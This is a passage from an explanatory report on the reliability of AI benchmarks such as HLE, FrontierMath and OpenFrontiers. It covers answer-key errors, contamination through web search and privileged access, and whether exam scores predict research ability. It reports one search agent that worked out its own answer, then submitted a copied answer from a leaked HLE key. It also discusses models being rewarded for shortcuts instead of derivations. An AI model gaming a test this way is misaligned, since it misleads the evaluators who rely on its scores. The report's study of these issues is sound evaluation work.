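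A third case is more debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a second, usually smaller model draft text, which the main model accepts or rejects token by token. The chance of accepting a token is the main model's probability for it divided by the drafting model's, capped at 1. The question asked what share of tokens would be accepted if both models were the same. The ratio is then always 1, so the answer in the repaired key is exactly 1. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors use different routines for drafting and checking, and the results differ by small rounding errors. Zhai and colleagues say the original answer confuses theory with hardware, but an engineer might consider it the kind of practical knowledge that HLE's organisers wanted to test.

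Zhai and colleagues tested how much the repairs mattered by running each model five times on the text-only questions and scoring it on both the original and repaired versions. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired version | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
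| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that the repairs broke a tie.

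The two gains also show how many questions had a fault that could affect scores. If a model's score on the unchanged questions stays the same, dividing its overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that were changed. For GPT-5.2, 9.95 divided by 38.04 is 26%, and the figure is nearly the same for most of the other models. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer. Some of these faults were only garbled notation, which a good solver might still understand, and the models got 8 to 20% of the faulty questions right before the repairs.

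Every model also did better on the repaired questions than on the set as a whole. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of the repaired questions right but only about 24% of the others. Filtering would produce this gap, because it kept easy questions out of HLE unless their answer keys were wrong. Correcting the key makes such a question easy to get right.

The other explanation is that models helped write the new keys. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, and experts could review a question again if they all failed. Models also proposed repairs and commented on those proposed by two independent teams of specialists, though Alibaba's experts made the final decisions. This procedure is more likely to catch a wrong key when the models disagree with it than when their answers match it. If experts also favoured the models' answers in doubtful cases, scores would rise partly because the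 keys had been changed to match those answers. Alibaba tests its own Qwen models on the set, although Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much as its competitors. The size of the gains is therefore less certain than their direction.

The repairs also made the models look less overconfident. A model that is right and 90% sure counts as badly overconfident if the key is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28 on the changed questions, and from 45 to 36 on the whole set. Errors in the key therefore caused part of the overconfidence reported on HLE, though most of it remained. Models' confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on questions whose faulty wording was repaired, so low confidence may help auditors find such questions.

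### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath turned out to have even more faults than HLE's organisers had found in theirs. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags to be valid. A human review followed. On 12 June Epoch AI released version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

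| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 172 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 |

Models can help find errors in mathematics problems because the answers are so hard to guess. One of the public problems had a mistake in its wording, and Epoch AI found in January 2026 that several models had been giving 281718171540, the right answer to the problem as written. Two models are very unlikely to reach the same 12-digit number by luck, so their agreement is much stronger evidence of an error than agreement on a five-option biology question. If they agree with each other but not with the key, either they share a misreading or something is wrong with the problem, and a mathematician can check the argument to find out which.

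The same January check found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI re-marked the old answers and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI had to correct it and run the stronger models again. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Because the set has 48 private problems, each fault lowered the score of a model that could solve the problem by about 2 percentage points. Four months later, Epoch AI's wider review found errors in far more of the set.

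In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the day could solve at most 70% of the old version of Tiers 1 to 3, with another 10% set aside for faulty problems. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect solver would have levelled off at about 67%. Errors in the answer key may therefore largely explain the models' apparent limit.

The same goes for the ten unsolved problems on which GPT-5 failed 100 more times each. They were drawn from the 125 of the 290 private problems that were unsolved at the time. If a third of the 290, or about 97, had keys that no correct answer could match, roughly eight of the ten would have been among them, and GPT-5's failures on those would not be evidence about its ability.

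*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, in Backlist's digest of technology news, reports that correcting the key raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says version 2 shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead. Models had already made some of that gain before the correction, but the old key didn't count it.

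An AI-assisted review may miss a wrong key on a problem that the models can't solve, so any remaining errors are probably among the unsolved problems. Few errors are likely to remain in Tier 4, because AI systems have now matched the key on all 41 private problems. OpenAI's access to part of the set weakens this evidence for problems where only its models have matched the key, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also matched it on 36 of the 41.

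### The ceiling for a perfect solver

If a share *f* of the questions is faulty, a model's score *S* depends on the share *a* of sound questions that it answers correctly and the share *m* of faulty questions on which it happens to match the key:

$$S = (1-f)\,a + f\,m$$

A solver who is always right has *a* = 1. If the faults are all wrong answers in the key, it also has *m* = 0, so its score is 1 − *f*. The audits then imply these ceilings:

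| Questions | Estimated share faulty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, organisers' sample | 15.4% | 85% |
| HLE biology, chemistry and health, organisers' review | 18% | 82% |
| HLE text-only, implied by Zhai and colleagues' results | 26% | 74% |
| HLE text-only chemistry and biology, FutureHouse | 29% | 71% |
| FrontierMath version 1, fatal errors flagged | about 33% | 67% |
| FrontierMath version 1, all problems corrected or removed | 42% | 58% |

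These ceilings are probably somewhat too low, because a disputed answer in the key may be right and a solver can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a garbled question.

Claude Fable 5.1's score of 65.0% is below all of the HLE ceilings, but its accuracy on the sound questions could be higher. If 15.4% of the questions are faulty and the model never matches a wrong key, it answers 77% of the sound questions correctly. If 26% are faulty, it answers 88% correctly. That 88% falls to 83% if the model also matches the key on 15% of the faulty questions, about GPT-5.2's rate before the repairs. The uncertainty about the key is therefore at least as large as Fable 5.1's 8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. The lead itself is less affected, because both models faced the same faulty questions. If anything, a faulty key makes the gap between two models look smaller, since a better solver gains nothing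 on questions where the right answer is marked wrong.

A score well above the ceiling could mean that the auditors called too many answers wrong, that the model learned to guess what question writers intend, or that it has seen the key. HLE's questions are public, and a model that has memorised their answers will reproduce the key's mistakes. The clearest evidence of this would come from questions whose key is plainly wrong, like the one about the eye nerve. A model that reasons correctly should rarely match the key on these, so frequent matches would suggest contamination. The 8 to 20% that models scored on HLE's changed questions doesn't show contamination, because some of those questions had only a fault in notation.

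Scores from before and after a correction can't be compared directly. On Tier 4, the AI co-mathematician scored 48% before the correction, and GPT-5.5 scored 75% after it. If none of the 19 faulty problems was solvable under the old key, only about 30 private problems were solvable, and the co-mathematician solved 23 of them, or roughly 77%. On that assumption, the corrections could account for the whole difference. The assumption is probably too strong, but the two totals don't rule it out.

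Removing problems also changes a test's difficulty. Epoch AI dropped 7 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, and if those were harder than average, the new version is easier regardless of any corrections to the key. A fair comparison requires running both models on the same version, as Epoch AI has done for some older models, or scoring both only on the problems that never changed. The version will matter increasingly for HLE, because its organisers plan a regularly updated edition called HLE-Rolling, and a score on it will mean little without the date of the questions.

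## Whether correct answers come from recall, search or reasoning

If no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle, the straight lines joining every pair of 100 points on a circle divide its inside into 3,926,176 regions. A model asked for this number on a benchmark could get it right in at least four ways.

Suppose a model is asked for the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by drawing a straight line between every pair of 100 points on its edge. It could remember the formula, which is in textbooks, or look it up during the test. It could write a short program that counts the regions for one to five points, get 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, fit a fourth-degree polynomial to those values and evaluate it at 100. Or it could derive the answer. The circle starts as one region, and each new line adds one region plus one more for every earlier line it crosses. There are 4,950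 lines, and every set of four points produces exactly one crossing, which makes 3,921,225 crossings and a total of 3,926,176 regions.

Grading against the answer key gives all four methods the same mark. But the polynomial is only a guess based on five counts. A solver who assumed that the same counts keep doubling would predict 32 for six points, when the correct count is 31. A model that remembered or looked up the formula may be unable to answer a similar question that no textbook covers.

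Testers can rule out some of the ways a model might reach a correct answer. Closed-book testing rules out search, and unpublished questions make it unlikely that the model remembers the answer, though it may still remember the method. Asking for a proof shows when the model has fitted a curve instead of deriving the answer.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath should be hard to answer from memory, because its problems were new and nearly all unpublished. But in January 2025, a dispute broke out over how much of the benchmark OpenAI had seen. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

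Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. OpenAI claimed that o3 scored about 25% on the benchmark, when the best published scores were under 2%.

Fortune (2025) reports that a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the discussion site LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not been told about the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. That explains why Epoch AI did not tell the public, but Epoch AI says the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Most contributors had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's account of the contractor's post.

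Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath material. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader offered to bet at even odds that the company would refuse to put the agreement in writing. Even if OpenAI kept the agreement, it could have used the problems in other ways, such as choosing between versions of a model. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development at all. Outsiders could not check this, because Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

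### Comparing accessible and held-out problems

Epoch AI later compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the accessible and held-out problems. By then OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. For Tier 4, it had both statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and neither for the other 20. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

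| | Solutions accessible to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% (123 of 237) | 42% (22 of 53) |
| Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |

On Tiers 1 to 3, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but on Tier 4 it did much better on problems for which OpenAI had neither the statements nor the solutions. Epoch AI says neither difference is statistically significant.

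For numbers as small as those on Tier 4, the usual method is Fisher's exact test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, those 18 successes would be spread over the 48 problems at random, and the chance that exactly *k* of them fell among the 20 held-out problems would be

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{28}{18-k}}{\binom{48}{18}}$$

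On average, 7.5 of the 18 would be held-out problems. The chance of 11 or more is 3.5%. A two-sided test also includes results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely as the one observed. Here those are 4 or fewer, which add 3.3%. The total is about 7%, just above the customary 5% threshold.

So even a gap of 30 points, with one rate more than double the other, could be luck. By the same calculation, with 18 problems solved in all, the result would have been significant only if at least 14 of them were accessible ones, which would mean success rates of at least 50% on the accessible problems and at most 20% on the held-out ones. If access had raised the model's success rate from 30% to 50%, the test would usually have failed to detect it.

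Tiers 1 to 3 have more problems, but only 53 are in the held-out group. The standard error of the difference is 7.6 points, so chance would produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in six. A gap would have to be about 21 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The holdout is also weaker here, because OpenAI has the problem statements and could have paid mathematicians to solve the problems.

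Like GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5 Pro solved a larger share of Tier 4's held-out problems than of its accessible ones when tested in October 2025. Epoch AI reports that it solved five held-out problems (25%) and three accessible ones (11%) at least once. But the two models' results are not independent evidence, since the held-out problems may be easier. They may also have had fewer mistakes, as both models took the test before Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Comparing the gap for OpenAI's models with the gap for other companies' models would help, because any difference in difficulty between the two groups of problems would affect them all.

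The latest models show no such gap. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% on the corrected Tier 4, in a run that Epoch AI started on 29 September 2026. Epoch AI removed seven problems in the correction, so at least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems should still be in the set. If OpenAI's access hasn't changed, the company hadn't seen the solutions to these problems, so access can't explain Sol's correct answers to them, though it may have helped earlier models.

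Published work can also provide a shortcut, as it did on First Proof. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI considers web searches fair because the problems are not public and mathematicians look up papers too. Although the author meant to test a different skill, finding a useful theorem in an old preprint is also a research skill.

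### Finding the answer key online

HLE's questions and answers are public, so a model that can search the web may find the answers there. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Scale AI, checked whether three of Perplexity's search agents did this. The researchers recorded every source the agents retrieved and flagged any copy of the test on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. Some users with access to the restricted HLE dataset had uploaded unrestricted copies to the site.

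Each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the HLE questions. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the answer in the copy, and submitted the copied answer. Accuracy on questions with a retrieved copy was more than 10 points higher for one agent and 20 points higher for another.

Those questions might have been easier anyway, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. The questions make up 3.4% of the test, so this source of leakage added only about half a point to an agent's overall score. Half a point is too little to explain much of the progress on HLE, though it could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

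Answers may also have leaked on sites other than Hugging Face. Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before HLE's release. Scores stayed well above those without search, so much of the benefit came from pages that couldn't have contained the published answer key. But scores were lower than with unrestricted search, especially for the agent that searched most thoroughly. Some of the excluded pages may have discussed the questions, while others may just have been useful sources. The date filter also relied on incomplete information about when pages were published.

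On GPQA, none of these restrictions made much difference. The agents could answer most of its questions without searching, so they had little to gain from finding the answer key. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page on any of the tests. Han and colleagues suspect that these agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews, in which case better tools would make the problem worse.

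*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of search results for medical questions: those that merely point to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contain the question or its source without the answer, and pages that contain both. The main test used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning are open to inspection. On 149 medical questions from HLE, the agent scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it.

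The paper reports that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This seems to be the difference between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the 77 where no benchmark or exam site appeared in the search results. That comparison assumes the 77 questions were as hard as the rest. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the agent got 90% right when no such site appeared and 86% right when one did, so the same method would imply that contamination lowered the score. A likely reason is that the agent searches longer on hard questions and so is more likely to come across such a site.

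Counting the answers that the agent found gives a more direct estimate of how much copying helped. The agent retrieved a page with both question and answer for only 3 of the 149 HLE questions, so copying could account for at most about 2 of the 9.4 points it gained from search. The automatic detector may have missed some cases, since it caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified in another question set.

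Answers to older exams are much easier to find online than answers to HLE. The agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, and its accuracy on most of those was over 97%. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another medical exam set. HLE answers may also become easier to find as more websites copy it.

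### Scores with and without search

Most of what search adds to an HLE score therefore seems to come from ordinary sources, but the gain varies a lot between models. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without the web and 38.6% with it in 2025, so about a third of its correct answers depended on search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed 2.0 solved 50.2% of HLE questions without tools and 58.2% with them, counting a question as solved if the model got it right in at least one of four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.6 gained 5.8 and 9.0 points from tools.

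The figures for Grok and Seed are not strictly comparable, because four attempts give a model more chances to remember or work out an answer. They still show that a recent model can answer about half of HLE without looking anything up, though it may have remembered some of those answers rather than worked them out.

Search and memory can also work together, when a model remembers a likely answer and uses the web to check it. *LiveBrowseComp* tested for this using BrowseComp, a set of questions written to require long web searches. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of them in four attempts without web access. The researchers then gave six models a search tool and a fixed library of documents, with everything that supported the right answer removed. The models' average score was 26.1% without search and fell to 6.2% with this tool.

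The researchers conclude that the models mostly use search to confirm guesses from memory and do badly when they find no confirmation. More than half of the models' search queries used information that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When models did retrieve supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. But the library still contained irrelevant documents chosen because they looked relevant, and these may have misled the models and caused part of the fall. Dropping a remembered answer after failing to confirm it may also be sensible caution, although the test counts it as a failure.

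The researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, so that models could not answer them from memory. Without search, every model solved fewer than 2% of them. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both. This suggests that a large part of the models' BrowseComp scores came from memory.

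### Rediscovering recent proofs

Rediscovery tests take the same approach in mathematics. *OpenFrontiers*, published in October 2026, contains 110 research problems that were open at the start of that year and have since been solved, plus 90 that remain open. The main test uses 50 of these, 40 solved and 10 open. For each one, a model has to write a Lean proof that two independent checkers accept. A correct yes or no gets no credit without a proof, since guessing would be right half the time.

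The seven agents were each a language model with software for running code and testing proofs. Each agent had one attempt of up to three hours per problem under each of three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the agents had no outside material. In the frozen condition, they could search arXiv, Wikipedia and other scholarly sites, but only versions from before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions had appeared. In the third condition, they had the live web, and the researchers logged every page the agents opened.

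Some agents stopped almost at once, and half of Claude Sonnet 5.5's closed-book attempts ended within about 20 seconds. The researchers ran everything again and told any agent that stopped early how much time it had left and what it could still try. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's closed-book total from two problems to seven and Sonnet's from none to four. The table gives the results of these longer runs on the 40 solved problems. The last column leaves out problems that the model may have been exposed to in training.

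| Model | Closed-book | Frozen sources | Live web | Closed-book, eligible problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 3 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 3 of 33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 19 |

Live web access made a large difference, mainly because it let agents find known solutions. Across the shorter and longer runs, agents with this access produced 181 accepted proofs. According to the logs, in 167 of these cases the agent had opened a page that contained or linked to a known solution, often with a Lean proof it could adapt. A typical case is Erdős problem 152, about sums of numbers from a special kind of set. Agents solved it in none of 28 attempts without the live web, but in 11 of 14 attempts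 with it. In each successful attempt, the agent first opened the problem's web page or discussion thread, which links to a finished proof.

The frozen sources didn't consistently help. They contained most of the background literature that a mathematician would have had in January 2026, so the agents were not failing only because they lacked earlier papers. The live web helped them almost entirely by giving them the solutions.

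Across all runs without the live web, the agents produced 53 accepted proofs, but these covered only eight problems, and three of those problems accounted for 44 of the proofs. People had solved all three with short constructions, and the researchers rated them less important than most of the others.

These results probably understate what models can do without the web. GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the seven, needed at least five times the time limit for each of its two successes in the FrontierMath Erdős run. But the comparison between conditions is fair, because each had the same time limit and checkers.

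### When the same model family found the solution

A problem solved after a model's training data ends should be safe to use for testing that model. *OpenFrontiers* also excludes any problem whose key mathematics came from an earlier or related model by the same company. This exclusion matters because OpenAI's models supplied the key mathematics for 21 of the 40 solved problems.

One of the 40 is Erdős problem 1, and GPT-6 Astra's disproof of it became public in September 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol's knowledge cutoff is the end of June, so the training text that the company collected from outside probably doesn't include the disproof. The cutoff doesn't show whether the company also trained Sol on Astra's answers or on problems that Astra had already solved. Either would let Sol reproduce an argument that nobody outside the company had seen.

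The exclusion may also discard real successes. If Astra could disprove the conjecture from scratch, a similar model may be able to as well, and testers can't tell a new disproof from a remembered one. The exclusion leaves few problems to test on, too. Once problems solved before the cutoff are also removed, 15 remain for OpenAI's models, 30 for Anthropic's, and five for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came out in September.

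Sol's results show no sign of this kind of leak. Closed-book, it solved 4 of its 15 eligible problems (27%) and 3 of the 25 excluded ones (12%), whereas recall would have produced a higher rate on the excluded problems. But people solved the three easiest problems, so those stayed eligible for OpenAI's models and raised the eligible rate. As with FrontierMath's held-out problems, the two groups differ in difficulty, and they are too small to settle whether a leak affected the results.

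### Correct answers without proofs

FrontierMath allows models to answer by fitting a pattern to a few small cases, because they can run code and Epoch AI scores only the final answer. Random guessing would almost never produce the answer 3,926,176, but a program can extrapolate it from five data points.

Training may encourage such shortcuts. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, explains that reinforcement learning often rewards a model only at the end of its work. If the reward depends on the final answer, a lucky extrapolation gets the same reward as a complete derivation, and the intermediate steps get no feedback of their own.

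In 2025, models were much better at giving correct final answers than at writing proofs. Petrov and colleagues had models write full proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to *OpenFrontiers*, even models that led competitions marked on final answers produced few complete and rigorous arguments. Later that year, Google researchers built IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems marked on the whole proof. In January 2026, Asperti and colleagues still found that models often got the final answer to competition problems right but did much worse when a problem needed depth, precision or planning over many steps.

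Models have since become much better at proofs. *OpenFrontiers* reports that language models have achieved perfect performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where judges mark full written solutions. First Proof's referees have also passed many of the models' proofs on research problems. Poor proofs from 2025 are therefore no longer good evidence about the leading models.

Astra may still find correct answers more reliably than it writes valid proofs. It got 40 of 41 final answers right on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but failed three of First Proof's ten problems, though those problems are different and may simply be harder. Epoch AI instructs each model to explain its reasoning before submitting an answer, so mathematicians could mark a sample of those explanations to estimate how many of the 40 correct answers rest on a valid argument.

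## Whether high scores predict performance at research tasks

Even if every correct answer on FrontierMath's Tier 4 came with a valid argument, a laboratory considering the model for a research project would still want to know how well the score predicts success at research. Critics say these exams leave out choosing the question, but an exam can omit much of a job and still predict who will do it well if the skills it omits correlate with the ones it tests.

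For exam scores to predict research performance usefully, models that rank higher on the exam should also rank higher at research, and a given score should correspond to a known level of research success. An exam could meet only the first condition. Its scores would then show which of two models is better at research, but not whether either is good enough for a particular task.

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If *n* models take both tests, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, then without ties

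$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Why scores rise together

Scores on most benchmarks correlate fairly well with each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones.

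Researchers have also looked for a single factor that could explain most of the differences between models' scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The figure is 79.4% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 19 models and five benchmarks. For comparison, psychologists typically attribute 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores to general intelligence.

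It is tempting to conclude that models have a general ability, which research would draw on as well. But scores can also rise together just because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a shared part, which grows with every generation of models, and a part specific to that test. If the shared part has variance σ<sub>g</sub>² across the models in the sample, and each specific part has variance σ<sub>s</sub>² and is independent of everything else, the ordinary correlation between the two scores is

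$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

In a sample that runs from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the standard deviation of the shared part might be three times that of the specific parts, which would give a correlation of 0.9. Among models released in the same few months, it might be only half that of the specific parts, and the correlation between the same tests would be 0.2. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated across a primary school but not within one class.

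Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models do differ. Among current models, the ranking depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra first on the organisation's general index in September 2026, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 led it by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version.

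The combined figures can also hide weak correlations between particular tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. But some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models, and in a sample that small, a correlation near zero is compatible with almost any true value.

Most of the tests in these analyses are also exams. Even a strong correlation between exam scores doesn't show that they predict performance at research, which has to be tested by giving models research tasks. According to the subtitle of *One Capability or Many?*, structural tests, which look at how scores vary together, and predictive tests give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work.

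### Questions drawn from research projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its questions on projects that interested working scientists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts broke the projects into 43 recurring kinds of task, such as working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum, and wrote or generated 1,125 questions about them. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, but on the new questions it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. No other model did much better in any of the four fields.

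The chemistry average combines very uneven results. GPT-5 correctly answered 85% of the questions about planning a synthesis, but 23% (7 of 31) of those about identifying a molecule from a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. A chemist whose project depends on reading spectra would learn little from either the 0.60 or the 0.86.

Song and colleagues take the gap between 0.86 and 0.60 as a sign that skill at exams does not guarantee the reasoning that discovery needs. But the new questions may just be harder. Some require things that experts can't do without software, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal atom from the structure around it, so a model that failed them might still match a scientist.

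A question's format also affects the score. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same questions about scientific data in two formats. On questions about the process that produced a result, GPT-5.4 scored 83% when it could choose from a list of answers and 47% when it had to produce its own. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 80.5% and 70%, so GPT-5.4 led by 2.5 points with the list but trailed by 23 without it. On questions about cause and effect, however, GPT-5.4 scored 12 points lower with the list than without it.

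Improvements on exams partly carried over to Song and colleagues' questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same base model, in all four subjects. But GPT-5 was only slightly better than its predecessor o3, and was clearly worse in 8 of the 43 kinds of task.

### Olympiad problems and research problems

OpenAI's FrontierScience allows a closer comparison because the same company built both its Olympiad and Research sets. Forty-two former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad problems, which have short answers. Forty-five scientists wrote the Research problems, each meant to resemble at least three to five hours of work on a real project. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set.

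Part of that drop comes from the marking. An Olympiad answer is marked right or wrong, while a Research answer needs seven points out of ten to pass, so an answer worth six counts as a failure. A model with an independent 54% chance of earning each of ten one-point items would reach seven points only about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 could therefore score 25% while typically getting slightly more than half of the work right. Real items are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

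The rankings differ as well. GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on Research and beat GPT-5.1, although it is the oldest of the three. This may not mean much, because the published Research set has only 60 problems, which puts the standard error at 25% between 5 and 6 points. Wang and colleagues also had no scientists take the test, so nobody knows how 25% compares with a specialist's score.

With more compute, GPT-5.2 did better on both kinds of problem, gaining about 10 points on Olympiad and 7 on Research at its highest setting. This is some evidence that the two draw on a common skill, though o3 did slightly worse on Research when it reasoned for longer.

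### From questions to projects

Song and colleagues also had four models work on eight whole projects. In each one, a model proposed candidates, such as molecules or equations. A simulator or another program scored them, a rule selected the best, and the model used the results to propose more. The projects involved tasks that the questions had tested, so the study could check whether good answers led to good results.

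| | Strong project results | Weak project results |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong on related questions** | organic molecules, gene editing, fitting equations to data, protein design, crystal design | planning a synthesis of several steps |
| **Weak on related questions** | metal complexes | a model of interacting magnetic spins |

The table sorts the projects by how Song and colleagues describe the results. Models' performance on the questions matched the project's result in six of eight cases. But six of the projects went well, and models were strong on the questions for six, so we would expect five matches on average even if the two were unrelated. With so few projects, one match more than that is very weak evidence that performance on the questions predicts project results.

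The two exceptions are more informative. No model did well on questions about metal complexes, which are metal atoms with other molecules attached. Yet three of the four models needed fewer than 100 proposals to find the complex whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field, out of 1.37 million candidates. A hundred random picks would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of including it. The models evidently didn't need prior knowledge of each complex's properties, because the simulator supplied them. They only had to identify which changes were helping.

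In the synthesis project, which required planning a whole route to a molecule, the models were strong on individual reactions but did no better than older specialised software. A single molecule written in invalid notation spoils a route, even if the rest of the chemistry is good. GPT-4o had the best results of the language models, ahead of GPT-5, mainly because it made fewer of these notation errors.

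No model came first in all eight projects. Song and colleagues used only one search method, and a different one might have changed the ranking. The models also had a lot of help, because people had chosen each goal, defined what counted as a candidate and built the program that scored the candidates.

### Proving theorems from papers

*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger part of a theorist's job. It uses 300 statements from papers at the three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. A model gets the definitions and earlier results it needs, in at most 10,000 tokens, and has to write a full proof. The researchers make a task harder by leaving out some of the intermediate results, which the model then has to find and prove itself. In the hardest version, it would have to prove the source paper's main theorem with almost nothing to build on.

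GPT 5.6 Pro proved 68% of the statements, Gemini 3.1 DeepThink 52%, Claude Opus 5 about 33% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Opus 5 scored only slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro here, but far higher on FrontierMath's Tier 4 (73% against 19%), although Gemini 3.1 Pro took the older version with the faulty answer key.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the token limit. Opus 5 ran out of tokens before answering on 162 of the 300 tasks. It proved about 98 of the other 138, or 71%. The tasks it finished may have been easier, so this doesn't show that it matches GPT 5.6 Pro, but its overall score of 33% is a poor estimate of how often it can find a proof. Predicting its performance in a laboratory would require knowing how many tokens the laboratory would allow.

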